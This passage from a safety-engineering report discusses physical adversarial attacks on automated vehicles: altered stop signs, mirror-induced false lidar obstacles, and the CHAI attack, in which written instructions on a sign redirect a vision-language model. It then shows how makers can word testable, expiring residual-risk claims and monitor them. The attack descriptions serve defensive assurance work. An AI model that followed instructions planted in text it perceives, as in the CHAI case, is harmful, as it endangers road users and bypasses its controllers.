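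Collision avoidance offers less protection against phantom signs, because the danger is being hit from behind. Attackers can also target collision avoidance itself. In tests described by USENIX, mirrors created false obstacles for the lidar of a full-size automated vehicle and triggered emergency braking. A 0.18-square-metre mirror costing under $60 produced a false detection that the software labelled "vehicle" with 74% confidence.

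### Mobileye's answer to the CHAI attack

The CHAI attack uses written instructions on a sign to redirect a vision-language model. Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a car that relied solely on such a model for sensing and control. The company combines several AI models with what it calls "mathematically provable safety guardrails" and does not consider the attack an issue.

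Mobileye's system has a Primary component that proposes a route, a Guardian that checks whether the route is safe and feasible, and a Fallback that proposes its own route. In Mobileye's example, the car must decide whether to brake, with the camera as the Primary, the radar as the Guardian and the lidar as the Fallback. If the camera and radar disagree, the car follows the lidar, so its decision always matches at least two of the three sensors.

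If three sensors vote, each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If an attack always fools one of them, such as the camera, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two is wrong, which is 19% of the time. If the attack always fools two sensors, the majority is always wrong.

The reply is convincing for a "Proceed" sign in front of a crosswalk full of people. Neither radar nor lidar can read the word, so the sign does not stop them from detecting the pedestrians. The reply is less convincing for Ismail's example of a sign that directs a robotaxi the wrong way down a one-way street. If the street is empty, there is no obstacle to detect, and the car would need its map or another source of traffic rules to reject the route.

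A proof about the guardrails would also depend on its inputs. A rule that keeps a provably safe distance from other vehicles can fail if the car has the wrong distance to them, which is what the stereo attack causes. To support Mobileye's claim in a safety case, the company could provide:

- tests in which people who know the whole design try CHAI-style signs on a complete vehicle, with results counted by what the car does
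- a record of which sensors and models each component uses, to show that one sign cannot influence both the proposed route and the check on it
- measurements of how often the components fail together on altered signs, including designs that the testers chose because they had already fooled one component
- the assumptions of the safety proof, with evidence that they still hold when someone attacks the sensors
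- tests on empty roads, where a wrong decision breaks a traffic rule but creates no immediate collision for the guardrails to prevent

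## How can a residual-risk claim be worded and kept valid when attackers adapt?

A maker can support a claim about altered signs if the claim covers only specified attackers, materials and results, and expires on a set date. After release, the maker has to look for evidence that one of these limits no longer holds. The risk from attackers outside the limits remains, but a reviewer can see what the claim does not cover.

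### From "robust" to a claim that a test can refute

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement that is demonstrable and that people can evaluate for truthfulness. The statement "the sign recogniser is robust to adversarial attack" fails on both counts. People can't evaluate it because nobody has agreed how many misses would make it false. If a researcher makes the car miss a stop sign, the maker can reply that the car is still robust in general. No test can demonstrate the statement either, because people can observe that a system has failed but not that it will never fail, as Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

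Herley also shows why predictions need a time limit. No one can disprove "Someone will fool this recogniser", because the attack may always come later. If the prediction includes a date, people can check it then.

The maker could add one limit at a time. All the figures here are invented.

1. Function: "The car reports stop signs on its path." This covers the whole car, with a stated model, software version and top speed. "The recogniser" might mean only a classifier that receives cropped images.
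2. Knowledge and access: "The attacker knows how the defences work and can borrow the car." Anyone can rent a popular model, and design details may leak.
3. Effort: "The attacker has up to ten working days." Without this limit, the claim would cover a laboratory with years to spend, and no affordable test could support it.
4. Perturbation: "The attacker uses printed material or projected light, and most drivers can still read the sign." A bag over the sign needs a separate argument.
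5. Outcome: "A miss means that the car has not reported the sign by the time it must brake."
6. Worst result: "The attacker's best design causes a miss on no more than 10% of approaches."
7. Date: "The claim lapses on 30 November 2027."

The outcome needs the most careful definition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car failed to display the sign before passing it. For speed limit signs, the study checked the display as the car passed, because the cars showed a new limit only then. An attack that makes the car read one sign as another is harder to score. If the car's memory keeps the first reading, the one taken farthest from the sign decides the result, but if later readings replace earlier ones, the one taken nearest the sign may decide it.

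Put together, the claim becomes:

> Until 30 November 2027, no attacker within the limits below will make this car model, running software version 4, miss a stop sign on more than 10% of approaches. The attacker knows the defences, can borrow the car and has up to ten working days. The attack uses printed material or projected light and leaves the sign readable to most drivers. The approaches are at up to 50 km/h, by day or night. A miss means the car has not reported the sign by the time it must brake.

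A single design within these limits would refute the claim. The testers' result, that they spent 60 days and found nothing worse than 10%, belongs in the safety case as evidence for a claim about cars on the road. The maker might prefer to make that result the claim itself, which would be safer for the maker, but no later attack could refute it because it describes only the past.

The effort limit leaves a loophole: the maker could dismiss any successful attack by saying that the attacker must have needed more than ten days. The parties could agree beforehand that a published design counts against the claim unless the maker shows that it took longer to develop. Copying a published design takes hours, so a new publication can make the claim false even though the car has not changed.

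A small slip in wording can also change what a requirement allows. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) requires that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the component should avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames, but it can also be read as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

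The maker should set the limits of the claim before testing. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) repeats a warning from other safety engineers that teams who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. For example, a team that already knows its car fails at night could easily limit the claim to daylight.

### What the new claim leaves out

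The rewritten claim does not cover phantom signs, placards with written instructions, older software or an attacker who has a month to prepare. Even within its limits, it allows a miss on one approach in ten. It also leaves out how often people alter signs and what happens after a miss. If one miss in twenty injures someone, the claim could still be true with injuries on up to 0.5% of approaches to an altered sign.

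The maker has to deal with the excluded cases elsewhere in the safety case. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the vehicle-level team if the AI system meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs. Under that rule, a recogniser team that has tested only printed material and projected light should report that it has no result for retroreflective patches.

A limited claim can still be valuable. *The HACMS program* describes how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved that it translates correctly. Those bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr had found in CompCert none of the middle-stage bugs that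 he had found in every other compiler.

A proof can also stop being enough when someone invents a new kind of attack. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals data by exploiting the way processors guess a program's next steps. A proof that considers only the program's instructions does not rule out such an attack. Attack tests support a claim less strongly than a proof does, which is a good reason to give a claim based on them an expiry date.

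### Evidence from testers who know the defence

Attack tests should come from people outside the development team, as the final test data does in Hawkins' example. These testers need the car, the recogniser's code and a description of every defence. Otherwise they may spend most of their time working out what a real attacker could learn from a leak or a borrowed car.

The budget determines what a failed search is worth. In an experiment described in a 1996 *Conference Report*, Tomas Olafson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University asked students to break into a computer system. The times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of finding nothing in *t* hours is

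P(no success) = e^(−*t*/μ)

where μ is the mean time to a success. With μ at four hours, a test that stopped after two hours would find nothing 61% of the time, and one that stopped after 12 hours only 5% of the time.

The same formula can set a lower limit on μ. If testers search for *T* days and fail, the maker can be 95% confident that μ is more than about *T*/3. A failed 60-day search therefore supports a mean of at least 20 days. But if the mean were 20 days, an equally skilled attacker with ten days would have a 39% chance of success (1 − e^(−10/20)).

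So even a budget six times the attacker's gives only moderate support to the claim above. The testers' extra access strengthens the evidence by an unknown amount, since they don't have to discover how the defence works. The formula also assumes that testers are no more likely to succeed on day 50 than on day one, which may not hold for stickers because people learn from failed designs. A reviewer should treat the calculation as a warning against short tests and openly accept the remaining doubt.

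Testing the whole car is slow but feasible. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, or about three minutes a run. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. A carmaker could spread the runs over several days and measure the light each time, as the researchers did.

To save driving, the testers can first try designs on the recogniser alone and take only the best to the track. If the approaches are independent, 29 without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a design is within the 10% limit. If the car misses the sign twice, the testers need 61 approaches in total, or about three hours at the researchers' pace. They should make these runs after choosing the design, because the best of many early results is partly luck.

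Their report should give the strongest result, which decides whether the claim still holds, along with the number of designs tried and the time spent on each. It should also give the average result, which helps the maker compare software versions.

An approval authority may repeat some of the tests. Under Regulation 155, authorities check a sample of a maker's security measures on a vehicle, and UNECE tells them to focus on risks that the assessment rated high. An official test of altered signs is therefore less likely if the maker rates them as a low risk.

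### Signs that the claim is failing

A *dynamic safety case* is one that engineers keep updating with data from vehicles in use. Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle for such a case, in which engineers start from a general template, fill it in as they design the vehicle, and monitor after release whether the case's assumptions still hold.

They do this with *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims, each with a threshold. In one of Loba and colleagues' examples, an automated truck must not drive in heavy snow, and the indicator is how often it fails to detect heavy snowfall. If the rate crosses the threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may only need to recalibrate the threshold, or they may have to change the truck and restructure the argument.

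A useful indicator of altered signs is how often cars' detections differ from the map at the same sign. Suppose cars normally miss a mapped stop sign on 0.5% of approaches, and 20 cars a day pass each of 100,000 such signs. If the maker investigates every sign that at least three cars miss in a day, chance alone will cause about 13 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four cars reduces this to about two false alarms a week. Stickers that always hide the sign from cars would then trigger an alarm after the fourth car.

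This monitoring can protect later cars, but not the first four. An overgrown branch would also trigger it, and is worth detecting. If cars with a different recogniser still report the sign, stickers become a more likely explanation than an outdated map.

The maker should decide in advance who responds to each warning:

| Warning | First response | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars miss one mapped sign | The fleet team alerts nearby cars and asks the highway authority to inspect the sign | Depends on the cause |
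| Police or road workers report stickers | The security team obtains photographs and tests a copy | False if the copy works within the limits |
| Researchers publish a new attack | The security team adapts it to the car | False if it works within the limits; otherwise the team reviews the limits |
| Engineers change the camera or software | The safety case's owner orders new attack tests | No longer covers the changed cars until they pass |
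| The expiry date arrives | The owner renews or withdraws the claim | Lapses if nobody renews it |

A year without warnings may only mean that nobody tried to attack the cars, so it does not justify renewing the claim without another search.

Recalibration also needs supervision, because raising a threshold is the easiest way to silence an alarm. A higher threshold may be reasonable if outdated maps are causing the disagreements, but if a new material fools the car, the attacker model is too narrow and the argument has to change. Loba and colleagues would also correct the general template, so that the omission does not carry over to the maker's next vehicle.

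### Who must act, and how quickly?

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation. Its headings include "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument", collection of field data, evaluation of field risk, and retraining and re-approval of the AI system. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), an article from an engineering software supplier, lists incident analysis as one use of the field data. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* adds anomaly detection and controlled over-the-air updates. The standard is voluntary and was written to address performance problems rather than attackers, but a manufacturer could use the same process for both.

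Where UNECE Regulation 155 applies, it legally requires vehicle makers to keep their risk assessments current and to monitor vehicles continually after registration. These duties cover altered signs only if the maker or the authority treats such signs as a relevant risk. Makers must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy rights, and they must check whether existing measures still work against new threats. The duties continue after production ends, until no vehicles of that type remain in use.

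Makers must report the results to the authority at least once a year and confirm that their protective measures are still effective. The authority can order a remedy, and if the report or response is inadequate, it may withdraw the maker's certificate for its security management system, which otherwise lasts up to three years. Attackers can share a sticker design online in far less time than one or three years, so makers should not use these periods as their own response times.

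UNECE requires makers to deal within a "reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response, but it sets no number of days. The delay can greatly affect a fleet's exposure. Suppose a fix for 100,000 cars takes ten days to develop and test, and then half of the remaining cars install it each week. The average car stays vulnerable for about 20 days, for a total of two million car-days. If owners instead have to visit a workshop, and take six months on average to do so once the fix is ready, the total is about 19 million.

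Some cars may never receive a fix, like the older Teslas that misread McAfee's taped sign. The maker would have to withdraw the claim for those cars and argue for their safety another way, perhaps by disconnecting cruise control from recognised speed limits.

Loba and colleagues insist that the safety argument must remain valid the whole time vehicles are in use. A new attack can suddenly make a claim false, so the manufacturer needs a fallback that it tested before release. For example, a driverless car might stop at every mapped stop sign regardless of what its camera detects, or stay out of the affected area. The manufacturer also needs to check updates, because it must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority may require another test.

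### Objections to limited claims

A maker could choose an attacker so weak that almost any car would pass. "An attacker with one hour and a black-and-white printer" is precise and testable, but resisting that attacker is little evidence of safety. But the original claim of robustness lets a maker leave the same limit unstated, which makes it harder for a reviewer to challenge. An outside assessor could also set a minimum. A sensible minimum would include every method that researchers have already used to fool a production car, unless the maker can show why it would not work on its own car.

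This answer is only partly satisfactory, because no standard yet sets such a minimum and makers will argue for different ones. Herley also points out that a successful attack reveals when a maker has wrongly assumed attackers cannot do something, but no observation reveals the wasted effort when it has wrongly assumed they can. For example, Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this could not disprove advice that longer passwords are necessary. Because such mistakes go undetected, the list of required tests tends to grow.

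Publishing a claim's limits might also help attackers. If the claim covers only daylight, an attacker will try the car at night. Wang, Xie and colleagues faced a similar problem after finding a vulnerable production car. They informed all four manufacturers and published a list of five models without revealing which four they had tested. The companies had agreed to this as part of the disclosure. Withholding the names made the cars harder to target, but it also kept owners from finding out which model had missed the stop sign.

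A maker could publish the claim and its expiry date but show the successful attack designs and detailed test results only to assessors. Regulation 155 allows for this, since authorities must treat a maker's know-how as confidential and makers may keep some documents on their own premises for inspection. If the claim excludes a whole condition, such as night driving, the maker should not hide that from people who rely on the car. It should test that condition or restrict the car's use.

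The most practical objection is that continual retesting takes too much work. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, describe manual upkeep of assurance cases as slow, resource-intensive and prone to inconsistency in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the interviewees' organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. The interviews also suggested that the burden of verification leads people to take shortcuts.

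Several measures could reduce the work. Chen and colleagues propose structured templates that software can turn into safety-case diagrams. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend selling fewer hardware variants, which would leave fewer combinations to test. AI agents can search for new sticker designs between the larger tests that people run. The maker can also stop testing an old design once newer ones consistently outperform it on the current car.

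The driving costs little. At three minutes a run, 61 approaches for each of the ten best designs would take about 30 hours per car model. Skilled testers cost more, and a small company might not be able to afford a 60-day search every year. It could make a narrower claim and restrict where its cars drive, but it should not renew the broader claim without new evidence.
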